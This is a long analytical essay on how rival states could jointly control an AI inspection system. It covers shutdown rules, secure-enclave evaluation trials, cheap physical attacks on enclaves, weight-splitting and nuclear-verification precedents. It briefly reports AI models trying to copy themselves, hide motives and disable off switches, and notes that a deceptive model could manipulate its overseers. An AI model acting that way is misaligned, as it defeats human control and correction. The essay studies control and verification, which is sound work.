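Britain had already decided to shut the missiles down permanently. Hansard (1962) records Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, telling Parliament on 1 August that the Thor arrangements would end during the following year. He thought the missiles were expensive and too vulnerable to be of use after a Soviet first strike. Britain may also have wanted to avoid taking over the maintenance bill, which the US Air Force paid for only five years, according to *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*, an online history. The first squadron stood down in January 1963, a month before the agreement's five-year minimum term ended. The agreement did not oblige Britain to keep any missiles ready to fire, or set out what would happen if the United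 States removed its warheads. A party to an inspection agreement could use the same kind of gap to remain in the agreement while the AI sat idle.

### Who gains when an inspection AI stops

An inspection AI is meant to run for years, so the parties need rules for starting, stopping and restarting it, and the number of parties who must agree can differ for each. Suppose states A and B each host a copy of the same AI. Both must agree to start or restart it, but either may stop it. A stop applies to both copies, so that neither state can end the other's monitoring while continuing its own.

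Under the rule for starting, neither state has to admit a system it has not accepted. A state with something to hide gains from delay and can keep finding objections to the tests. The other state can limit the damage by withholding its own concessions until the AI is running. A deadlock is least dangerous at this stage because neither state depends on the AI yet.

Once the AI is running, B might find signs that the AI's reports are leaking secrets from B's laboratories. B would want to stop the AI within minutes. If B had to wait for A's signature, the leak would continue, and A might be the one receiving the secrets. This is a good reason to let either state stop the AI alone.

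But suppose that A has hidden a forbidden training run and the AI is due to examine the relevant logs on Friday. On Thursday A stops the AI and claims to have found a leak. B sees an alarm followed by silence, just as it would if the leak were real. A now has time to delete the logs or move the work elsewhere. Even a state with nothing to hide might stop the AI for advantage. If A has better satellites and spies than B, it loses less when both copies stop, and it could threaten a stoppage to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

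Requiring both signatures for a stop would help less than one might expect, because each host controls the electricity to the copy on its territory. A could still cut the power on Thursday, but doing so would break the agreement and give B grounds to respond, whereas the original rule gives A the right to do so.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a domestic power to order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The order would remain in force during any request for reconsideration, and the company would have to preserve the weights. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch, so a shutdown should not depend on the model's cooperation.

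The rule for restarting determines how much A gains. If both must agree, A can refuse indefinitely and so end inspection without leaving the agreement. If either may restart the AI alone, B can undo A's stop at once, even when the leak is real and the stop is needed.

| Power | Danger if either party may act alone | Danger if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A party runs a system that the other has not accepted | A party with something to hide delays inspection |
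| Stop | A party about to be caught interrupts the inspection | A party whose secrets are leaking cannot lawfully end the leak |
| Restart | A party turns a leaking system back on | A party about to be caught makes the pause permanent |

A fixed penalty for stopping the AI would not separate the honest party from the cheat. Suppose A is cheating and would lose 100 units of whatever it cares about if caught, while B is honest and would lose 50 from a real leak. A penalty of 40 would let B stop a leak but would not deter A, who would accept it to avoid losing 100. A penalty above 100 would deter A, but B would then put up with the leak.

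The parties would do better to attach a consequence to stopping the AI that hurts only a party with something to hide. They could agree that any stop gives the other side the right to send human inspectors within two days to examine whatever the AI was about to check. This would be a nuisance for an honest party. If A stopped the AI on Thursday to hide something, it would only delay discovery until Saturday, unless two days were enough to remove the evidence. To guard against that, the cameras and logs could keep recording while the AI was off, with the records locked so that the parties could read them only together.

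With these additions, letting either party stop the AI and requiring both to restart it looks like a reasonable bargain. Its weak point is the visit, because a host may have accepted an AI to keep foreign officials from seeing its secrets, and it would have to let them in just when it believed those secrets were leaking.

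## An AI model held in a sealed computer: the trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested a way to use a model together without either seeing what the other had contributed. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, acted as the developer, and the institute acted as the tester. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, built the system. The model ran inside an enclave, which is supposed to hide the data inside it even from the machine's owner. If two states could rely on an enclave in the same way, a host could accept an inspection AI that neither side could copy, and the AI could examine the host's secrets without showing them to the other side.

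### The trial, step by step

If an outside tester sends its questions to a developer's model over the internet, the developer can read them and might later train a model on them, even by accident. The developer could give the tester the model's weights instead, but it would then risk losing control of a file that can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a company may want to keep its weights even from some of its own staff.

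*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, replaced the institute's confidential data.

Each side put its contribution on its own server, next to a mock version with the same form but invented contents. A researcher from either organisation could use the mock versions to write a test program without seeing the real model or data. The researcher then submitted the program to both sides, with rules on how it would use their material and who would receive the result. Staff at both organisations read the program and the rules, and either side could refuse. Staff could also check the enclave's attestation, the signed statement of what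 software it was running, through services from Microsoft and Nvidia. A shared log recorded every action.

The model and the questions were sent to the enclave, encrypted, only after both sides had signed. The enclave was on a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. It ran the agreed program, sent the result to the researcher who had started it, erased what was left and shut down.

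Anthropic never saw the questions and the institute never saw the weights, but each learned something about the other's material. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. That did no harm with GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but a developer would want to hide that of its latest model.

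The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and the questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so writing and approving the program took about 96 per cent of the time. Beers and Toner give a much less exact figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. Trask and colleagues regard the half-hour of human work as the main finding and want to shorten that work.

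Two rival states would probably want a longer review. Nobody in the trial had a reason to refuse approval or to slip something past the other side's reviewers, and the program only had to put a few questions to a small model. States that suspected each other would check every line of the program for hidden tricks. They could limit the delay by approving an inspection program once and running it daily on fresh data, though each change to the program would need another review.

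### A second trial, with real secrets

OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central aim, because the two organisations had no actual secrets in the enclave. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets, in which it supplied a commercial Gemini model and outside testers supplied confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own.

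This time the parties also wanted to hide some of their code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. A party may black out parts of its program if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden parts against the list, and the other side can then approve a program that it cannot fully read.

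The method did not fully work for Gemini, which depends on software components that Google keeps private. Replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect everything. That was reasonable for a partner of Google's, but a state that did the same would be letting a rival run code it had not inspected next to its secrets.

A program that cannot reach the network could still leak secret data through its result. If it reports a score to ten decimal places, for instance, the last few digits could carry a fragment of that data. A program allowed to answer only "pass" or "fail" can reveal very little in each run, but an inspector would often need to know what failed and where. The parties would have to decide how much detail was worth the risk.

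Either party to the 2026 trial could pay for the enclave and launch it. Only the party that did so could switch it off. Otherwise the two had equal rights, since the enclave ran no code until both had approved it. For an inspection AI, this amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, under which both parties must approve every update, including repairs.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could contain a very capable model. If the model altered its own weights or restraints, the software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop at once. It isn't clear that this would work as they describe, because the attestation relies on measurements taken as each layer of software loads, which might not register a change the model made afterwards.

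### What the largest models would need

The Gemini trial used a single H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen H100s. The largest models are on course to exceed that size, and Trask and colleagues say the next step is clusters of enclaves joined by encrypted connections.

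The 2024 trial team warned that in a cluster, the timing of messages between processors could reveal things about the model, even if nobody could read the messages. Using a cluster would also require the parties to agree on how to schedule long jobs, follow their progress and divide the bill. Beers and Toner were more optimistic in 2025, writing that the foundational research was done and only engineering remained. But the timing leak looks more like an open research question, at least if a state is monitoring the messages.

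An inspection AI might be small enough to run on one processor, particularly if it only had to search logs or watch video. But if it had to test other AI models, the model being tested would also have to run in the protected machines, and states will most want to check the largest models.

### Whom the parties have to trust

An enclave's manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign its attestations. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues say the machine's owner and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections.

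A British institute testing an American company's model can probably accept that assumption, but it suits the United States and China poorly. China could object that the owner and the manufacturer of an American chip in an American data centre answer to the same government. China has an alternative supplier in Huawei, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists alongside Nvidia and Google among the companies that have built or announced such protections. But the United States would have the same objection to a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre.

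Two states could run the same inspection AI on two machines, one from each side's manufacturer, and compare the reports. If one manufacturer had rigged its machine to overlook violations, the reports would disagree. The parties would have to tolerate small differences, because a model can give slightly different answers on different chips. Running two machines would also double the risk of theft, because each would hold a complete copy of the weights and a flaw in either could expose it.

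The software around the model needs checking too. Ideally, anyone can rebuild it from its public source code and get exactly the same file, so that a hash in the attestation matches code that people have read. In the Gemini trial, nobody outside Google could reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it required private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The testers were using the enclave to keep their questions from Google, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement increased how much they had to trust the company. Two states would each have to verify the enclave for themselves.

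### Attacks that cost under a thousand dollars

In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham showed that some of the most widely used enclaves do not withstand someone with physical access to the machine. Their attack, called Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from servers with Intel and AMD protections.

*TEE.fail*, which came weeks later from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works against newer servers. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI processors and run AI software without protection while the machine appears secure. An inspecting state that checked such a machine from abroad would receive a validly signed but false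 statement that the machine was secure.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the TEE.fail attack, because the company considers physical attacks outside what its product is meant to prevent. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to resist someone with physical access.

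A company that rents a computer from a large cloud provider may accept the manufacturers' position, since the provider guards the building and has a reputation to lose. An inspection AI on the host's territory needs the protection Schneier has in mind, because the host is the attacker the other party fears most.

The two trials relied on the same families of AMD, Intel and Nvidia protection that TEE.fail defeated. Nobody has reported an attack on either trial, and both took place in the data centres of large companies. But Trask and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. That claim is hard to reconcile with the published attacks. Their argument about collusion also needs to change, because a skilled owner may no longer need the manufacturer's help.

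Scher and Thiergart warned about well-resourced states in 2024 because Nvidia had not designed its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks and AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. They thought that if the flaws could not be fixed, it could take several years to guarantee even simple things, such as that the right model had run and that no secrets had leaked. If anything, their warning now looks too mild. University researchers did what they had feared from states, using cheap equipment but a lot of expertise. For now, no state should rely on an enclave alone to protect an inspection AI in a rival's building.

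Developers' ordinary security doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, but both work for the same company, and the requirement was one of a set of measures aimed mainly at attackers other than states. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights on five levels and reserves the highest for defence against the most capable states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by such states without their government's help. Under joint custody that help would create a new difficulty, because the government best placed to defend the weights on its territory is also the one the other party suspects.

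### Pieces of the weights in several countries

States could divide an AI model's weights among themselves so that none of them holds a complete set. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes this for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that once ran the world's communications satellites. It would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them to the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

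The proposal names nine likely founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. With those nine, six would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so any four could block it. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most ordinary business, but it could not decrypt the weights alone. China could join later but would not be a founder, so it would not hold a part.

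Dividing the weights this way adds little computation, because the members assemble them only when they load the model. But every restart would need the quorum again, even after a power cut.

The larger weakness is that a computer running the model has all the weights in usable form, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, in case the United States tried to take over the data centres. A switch could stop the machines, but it would not delete a copy of the weights that someone had already made. The proposal qualifies its plan for dividing the weights with "if technically feasible", and its author describes the proposal as work in progress.

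### Computing on encrypted weights

A computer can, in principle, run a model without ever decrypting it. Suppose a state wants a rival's computer to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. The state adds a secret 40 to the first and a secret 70 to the second, and sends 43 and 75. The computer returns 118, and the state subtracts the 110 it added to get 8. Fully homomorphic encryption uses far more complicated mathematics to allow multiplication as well as addition. Together, these two operations are enough for any computation, including running an AI model.

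*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, applies this to joint control. Several custodians would each hold a share of the key, and a quorum would have to act before anyone could query the model or read its answer. A further technique would hide the workings of the program that combines the shares, so that nobody saw the whole key. If the model behaved badly, the custodians could make it unusable by destroying enough shares.

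According to the post, the system would need so much computing power that it could not compete with an ordinary model, though the post gives no figures. One reader objected that people have to see the decrypted answers, so a deceptive model could still manipulate them. Another thought that a physical switch with several keys would do nearly the same job with less trouble. The proposer replied that a stolen model could still run elsewhere after someone pressed the switch, whereas encrypted weights are useless without the key. This is a strong reply for an inspection AI in a rival's building, because the host could take the computer apart and find nothing it could use.

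The scheme has two drawbacks for inspection that the forum discussion does not make clear. The key holders would have to cooperate for every answer, so with a 2-of-2 rule either state could hold up any report. Encryption hides the weights but does not prove that the host ran the agreed computation. The host could feed the model altered records or run only part of it, so the inspecting party would need separate proof that it had done neither.

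### Guarded copies at a shared site

The least technical option is to put the model in a building that both parties guard, such as Scher and Thiergart's mutually trusted data centre. Testers there would not need the line-by-line code approval that an enclave requires. Scher and Thiergart also consider having inspectors live on site and limiting their contact with their own country, which would make it harder for them to carry secrets home.

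Something close to this already exists within one country. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, signed agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models in classified settings. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had already carried out more than 40 evaluations. Unlike rival states, the companies and the centre are subject to the same laws and courts.

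A shared site slows the computer down very little, but the parties have to build it and pay guards from both sides for as long as the model is in service. Neither side's guards could easily carry the weights out while the other's were watching. The host state could still cut off the site's electricity or send in soldiers. Moving the site to a third country would let that country do the same.

| Way to hold the weights | Cost | Who can block use | What a thief needs |
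|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Less than 5 per cent of the processor's speed | The host, by switching it off, or any party whose approval the code needs | Access to the machine, expertise, and equipment costing under $1,000 |
| Encrypted pieces | Little extra computing, but a quorum at every start | Any four of nine founders in Forethought's plan, or either of two states | Enough pieces, or access to the machine while the model runs |
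| Computing on encrypted weights | Extremely high | Enough key holders to deny a quorum, for every answer | Enough shares of the key |
| Guarded copies | A building and guards from both sides | The state where the site stands | A way past both sides' guards, or control of the site by force |

The parties could combine three of these. A divided key would protect the weights in storage, an enclave would protect them while the model ran, and guards from both sides would keep anyone from attaching a device to the enclave. A thief would then have to get past the guards and break the chip's protections.

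With this combination, the host must choose between having the shared site on its premises, with foreign guards there permanently, and sending its encrypted records elsewhere, to a machine whose protections researchers have already broken. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations so that monitoring reveals less. This would make foreign guards easier to accept at a site where the AI inspected other AI models, but an AI that monitored a weapons site would still need cameras there, wherever its processor was.

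### When the supplier holds back

A developer can still refuse to supply a model, even if an enclave would make supplying it safer. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the UK institute, its partner in the 2024 trial. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and that Anthropic had not explained why. TNW had not independently confirmed the report.

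Other reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. But he said that anyone who relies on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. These tests rested on voluntary agreements, and Britain and the United States are close allies. States that relied on a rival's company to maintain their inspection AI would have more reason to worry.

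They could protect themselves by placing a copy in escrow with an outside holder. The deposit would have to include the weights, the instructions, the tools, the software that runs the model, and a set of test questions with the answers that the accepted version gave. Once a year the holder could load the copy into an enclave in front of all the parties and check that it still gave those answers. The holder should not have the whole decryption key, or it would become the easiest place to steal the model from.

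The conditions for release are harder to write than the list of contents. Suppose the holder must give each party a copy if monitoring stops for 30 days. A state that wanted a private copy to practise on could get one by stopping the monitoring for that long. Releasing the model only to another jointly guarded site would be safer, because a stoppage would then give no party a copy of its own. The parties would have to prepare the second site before they fell out.

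Escrow also protects only against losing the model. If a supplier goes out of business or its government forbids it to continue, the parties can keep using the deposited copy. But the copy doesn't help the other party if the host disconnects the cameras and stops handing over its logs, because the AI would have nothing to inspect.

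## Warhead-measuring instruments that neither state may hold alone

The sealed computer in the Anthropic trial had forerunners in nuclear disarmament. From the late 1990s, laboratories in the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway worked on instruments that could measure the plutonium from a warhead and report only "yes" or "no". The laboratories had to work out who could be alone with such an instrument before and after it took a secret measurement. Two states would face the same problem with the machine that runs an inspection AI.

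### Why both sides want the last look

Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies show the proportions of its isotopes. A state dismantling a warhead may want to prove that a sealed container holds weapon plutonium, but the full reading could reveal secrets. The usual solution is an information barrier, a shell of hardware, software and procedures around the detector and its electronics. A computer inside the barrier compares each reading with a threshold the parties have agreed on, and a green or red light outside shows the result. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the light is green for both 2.1 kilograms and 6 kilograms.

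A green light could come from a rigged instrument. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009), a conference paper, describes a "hidden switch" that lets the operator force a false result. A host could use such a switch to pass off a fake as a warhead and keep the real one. The barrier that protects the host's secrets would also hide the switch from inspectors.

Certifying that an instrument will not leak is fairly easy on its own, and so is authenticating its readings. But MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that each party will insist on the last private inspection. Suppose the inspecting party has the instrument in its own laboratory on Monday and the host has it on Tuesday, before it goes into use on Wednesday. The host can spend Tuesday looking for a hidden recorder, but it could also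 install a hidden switch. If the inspecting party has the instrument last instead, the host has to worry about a hidden recorder. The host also has a reason to keep the instrument after the measurement, because it may still contain traces of the reading, so the inspecting party cannot take it home to check it.

Usually one side builds the instrument and the other gets a chance to check it. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectors build it. In *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, American hosts showed their own instrument to a Russian delegation. The Russians chose which sample the Americans would measure again, and the Americans shut the equipment down before inviting them to approach it. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, say the inspecting party often has very limited opportunity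 to authenticate an instrument built by the host.

They acknowledge that the host demands total confidence while the inspecting party settles for "appropriate" confidence. They think two things reduce this imbalance. The parties usually take turns as host, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment later, and either party can veto the design. But the veto doesn't protect against what the host does to the instrument after both parties have approved the design.

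### The Trilateral Initiative and the device built at Sarov

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the aim was to let the two countries place material from their weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in a secret form. Inspectors would seal the containers after the first measurement, then measure the material again before and after it was converted to a less sensitive form.

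The three parties never settled how to authenticate the instruments. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports Shea's explanation that anything one party did to authenticate an instrument could make it less credible to the others. The initiative ended in 2002. Shea says new administrations in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". It left behind a model agreement that Shea and Rockwood think states could still use (*Nuclear Disarmament*).

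Work on one of its instruments, the AVNG, continued after it ended. All three parties helped with the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear institute in the closed city of Sarov, built it, according to Smith in *AVNG*. The contract dates from November 2001, and VNIIEF demonstrated the finished device in June 2009. The device tested whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapon material.

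*AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, describes two modes. In the classified mode, the lights were the device's only output. In the unclassified mode, an external screen also showed the full measurements, so that observers could compare them with the known properties of a test sample. The device could enter the unclassified mode only when it held a modified container with grooves too distinct to be mistaken for wear.

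An open mode for testing creates an opportunity to cheat, because a rigged device could measure correctly when the screen was on and give false results when it was off. The designers therefore used two computers. Only the control computer had information about which kind of container was inside and whether the screen was allowed to be on, and it could not pass any information to the measurement computer. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues say in *AVNG Authentication Features* that this forced the device to perform the same measurements and calculations in both modes.

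The separation was a good idea, but it probably did not prevent every way to cheat. The measurement computer still received the detector's readings, and a dishonest programmer who knew the test samples could have written software to recognise them. Using samples unknown to the host would help, but the Los Alamos team found it hard to think of a way to put one inside an instrument in the host's building without the host knowing which sample it was.

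At the three-day demonstration, the American observers sat in a conference room while the Russian operators ran the device in a secure area. The two groups spoke by telephone, and a camera recorded everything for the observers to watch each afternoon. To check that the recording was genuine, the observers asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's film. The observers chose which sample the operators would measure next. Once, they asked for a calibration with an empty container instead of the one with radioactive sources, and the device responded correctly.

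These checks were better evidence about the film than about the device. They showed that the operators had done what the observers asked that day, but they could not rule out a hidden switch. MacArthur and colleagues also say that the project explored some of the issues in joint development but was not truly joint. VNIIEF built the device, kept it on its own premises and operated it. The seals that Thron and colleagues describe were on the test plutonium, which another Russian institute had measured and sealed before shipping it to Sarov. Thron and colleagues set out no procedure for repairs. If VNIIEF had repaired the device, the host would have been alone with it again, and the inspecting party would then have had to authenticate it again.

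### A barrier designed by Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Only Britain of the two has nuclear weapons, so they had to work without sharing anything that could help someone make a bomb. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a cheap, battery-powered unit, made from ordinary commercial parts, that inspectors could easily examine for unauthorised changes.

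The unit consisted of separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any of them, and could then check the modules thoroughly. Swapping also made repairs simple, since the host could replace a broken module instead of working on it in private. After a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful.

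The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons site in Norway. They reversed their usual roles, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host and Britain as the inspector. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and its staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched. The barrier confirmed the cobalt all four times. But the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment, so the exercise did not test the conflict between authentication and certification.

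In a test of the seals, the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive and applied it to the host's seals, giving each a random pattern that was hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and later switched rapidly between old and new pictures to look for changes. This comparison worked very well, but applying and checking so many seals took a long time, and some peeled off the painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. According to the report, the method may be adequate for a short time, but over a longer period the host could use all the resources of a state to exploit any weakness. An inspection AI might spend months in the host's building between visits, giving the host that longer period.

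The exercise also left open an earlier question, which the two countries call the initialisation problem. The barrier could show that an object was consistent with a weapon, but not that it was the weapon the host had declared. An inspection AI that tests another AI model would have a similar problem, because the host could present a harmless model for testing and use a different one in its command system.

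The partners tested their barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they also wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read, but an inspector must also trust or check the program that translates it into instructions for the processor. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to those instructions.

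In 2015 the barrier was still a research tool, and the partners expected it to be difficult to use in a real inspection. Although the two countries were friendly and the barrier had only one narrow task, they described authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping track of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming".

### Ten identical units

To resolve the dispute over who gets the last private look at the instrument, the Los Alamos team proposes making several copies. The parties design the instrument together, and the host certifies every copy. The inspecting party then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and others to take home. The copies it takes home have never measured anything secret, so the host can let them go and the inspecting party can dismantle them. The parties put any remaining copies under joint seal as spares, test the chosen copy together and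 use it. This gives the host the last private look at the copy in use, while letting the inspecting party spend as long as it likes examining copies that should be identical.

Suppose the host supplies ten units and the inspecting party takes four away to dismantle. If the host has altered five of the ten, the chance that all four dismantled units are unaltered is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7, or about 2.4 per cent, so altering half the units would be reckless.

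A careful cheat would alter only one unit. The inspecting party then has a 40 per cent chance of taking it home and finding the alteration. The altered unit has a 10 per cent chance of being the one in use and a 50 per cent chance of being among the five spares. The table gives the odds for other numbers, assuming that anyone who dismantles an altered unit notices the alteration.

| Altered units out of ten | Chance that the inspecting party finds one | Chance that the unit in use is altered and the inspecting party finds none |
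|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

Altering a second unit barely improves the host's chance of success but raises the risk of exposure from 40 to 67 per cent. If the host alters only one unit, the chance that it is the one in use is 10 per cent. The parties can reduce that chance only by using a larger batch, not by dismantling more units, and they would need a hundred units to bring it down to 1 per cent.

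Whether these odds would deter a host depends on how much it would lose if caught. A host that altered one unit in a fresh batch before every visit would be four times as likely to be caught first as to succeed first. A state that expected only a diplomatic protest might still try. One that needed to cheat only once, to hide a single warhead, might also take the poor bet of a 40 per cent risk of exposure for a 10 per cent chance of success.

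The calculation covers only alterations made before the selection. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection is not a "panacea", because both the unit in use and the units taken home must stay unchanged afterwards. The host has to guard the chosen unit from certification to inspection so that nobody adds a recorder. The inspecting party has to watch the same unit from selection onwards, in a building that the host controls. It also has to watch the units it takes home throughout the journey, or the host could replace an altered unit with a clean one.

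Smaller modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport, so the parties could select individual modules rather than whole instruments, though very small ones are easier to lose track of. The joint spares must stay sealed for as long as the parties might need them. A spare can replace a broken unit without a private repair, but it has the same 10 per cent chance of being the altered one. The team wrote in 2012 that people often invoked random selection without understanding well how it would work in practice, and that taking it to extremes could be cumbersome and expensive.

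### What changes when the instrument is an AI

The parties could compare the hashes of all copies of an inspection AI's weights, so they would not need to select copies at random. They would have to compare the hashes on a computer they trust, because an altered machine could report the correct hash while running something else.

Nobody can compute the hash of a chip, and the attacks on enclaves showed that a chip's attestation can be false. The parties could instead open the chip and compare its circuits with the design, but this usually destroys it. Even two chips that nobody has tampered with differ, because each contains its own secret keys. The parties could therefore choose the machine at random and load the weights only afterwards. If they loaded the weights first, the inspecting party would take home four copies of a model that no state is supposed to hold alone.

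Dismantling AI machines for inspection would cost much more than dismantling radiation detectors. If a model with a trillion weights needs thirteen H100 processors, ten machines would contain 130, and the inspecting party would dismantle four machines containing 52. It might also miss an alteration. MacArthur and colleagues assumed that an inspecting party with enough time could completely reverse-engineer a unit's hardware and software, which is more plausible for a simple detector than for an AI processor. If a laboratory noticed only half of all alterations, the chance of catching a single altered machine would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, while the chance of using that machine would stay at 10 per cent.

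The model would break the Los Alamos team's rule against "black boxes", meaning parts that either party does not fully understand. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* also requires inspection equipment to be restricted to agreed tasks. The AVNG's software only compared a few numbers with thresholds, whereas a general AI model can do many things beyond the agreed tasks. The AVNG's designers could also ensure that the measurement computer received no indication of when it was being tested, but an AI might infer this from the documents it reads.

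Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data, verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. But the American and Russian inspections in his study mostly involved simple measurements, such as checks on declared missiles. The warhead instruments are a closer parallel to an AI that reads secrets, and none of the three programmes checked real warheads under a treaty.

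An inspection AI would also be harder to clear of secrets after use. The AVNG had no permanent memory for its measurements, and it erased its temporary memory after each session and whenever something unexpected happened, such as a fire or a power cut. The British-Norwegian barrier deleted its data as soon as it had shown the result. An AI model's weights do not change when it answers questions, so the parties could keep them fixed and check the hash again after the inspection. But the host's secrets could remain in the machine's working memory, the AI's saved notes, or the logs. If the parties let the AI learn from what it read, the secrets could end up in the weights too.

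Erasing everything would satisfy the host, but it would also remove the records that the parties need to settle a dispute or find out why the AI made a mistake. Jointly locked logs would preserve those records, but the parties would still have to decide what to do with the rest of the machine. A used AVNG could stay with the host because the only secrets in it were the host's. After an inspection, the AI's machine might contain both the host's secrets, which the inspecting party could not take home, and the weights, which could not stay with the host alone. The parties would have to guard the machine together until the next inspection, or destroy its memory in front of each other and start again with another machine.

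## Upgrading treaty instruments: the Open Skies cameras and the Votkinsk X-ray machine

The warhead-measuring instruments never entered service under a treaty, so nobody had to decide how to replace one. The parties to two other treaties did have to decide whether to accept new equipment. Under the INF Treaty, the United States wanted to add an X-ray machine to its inspection post outside a Soviet missile factory. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russia wanted to replace the film cameras on its observation aircraft with digital ones. Both treaties allowed such changes in principle, but the other side had to accept the specific machine. The parties to an inspection AI would likewise have to decide whether to accept each update.

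### How Open Skies approved a camera

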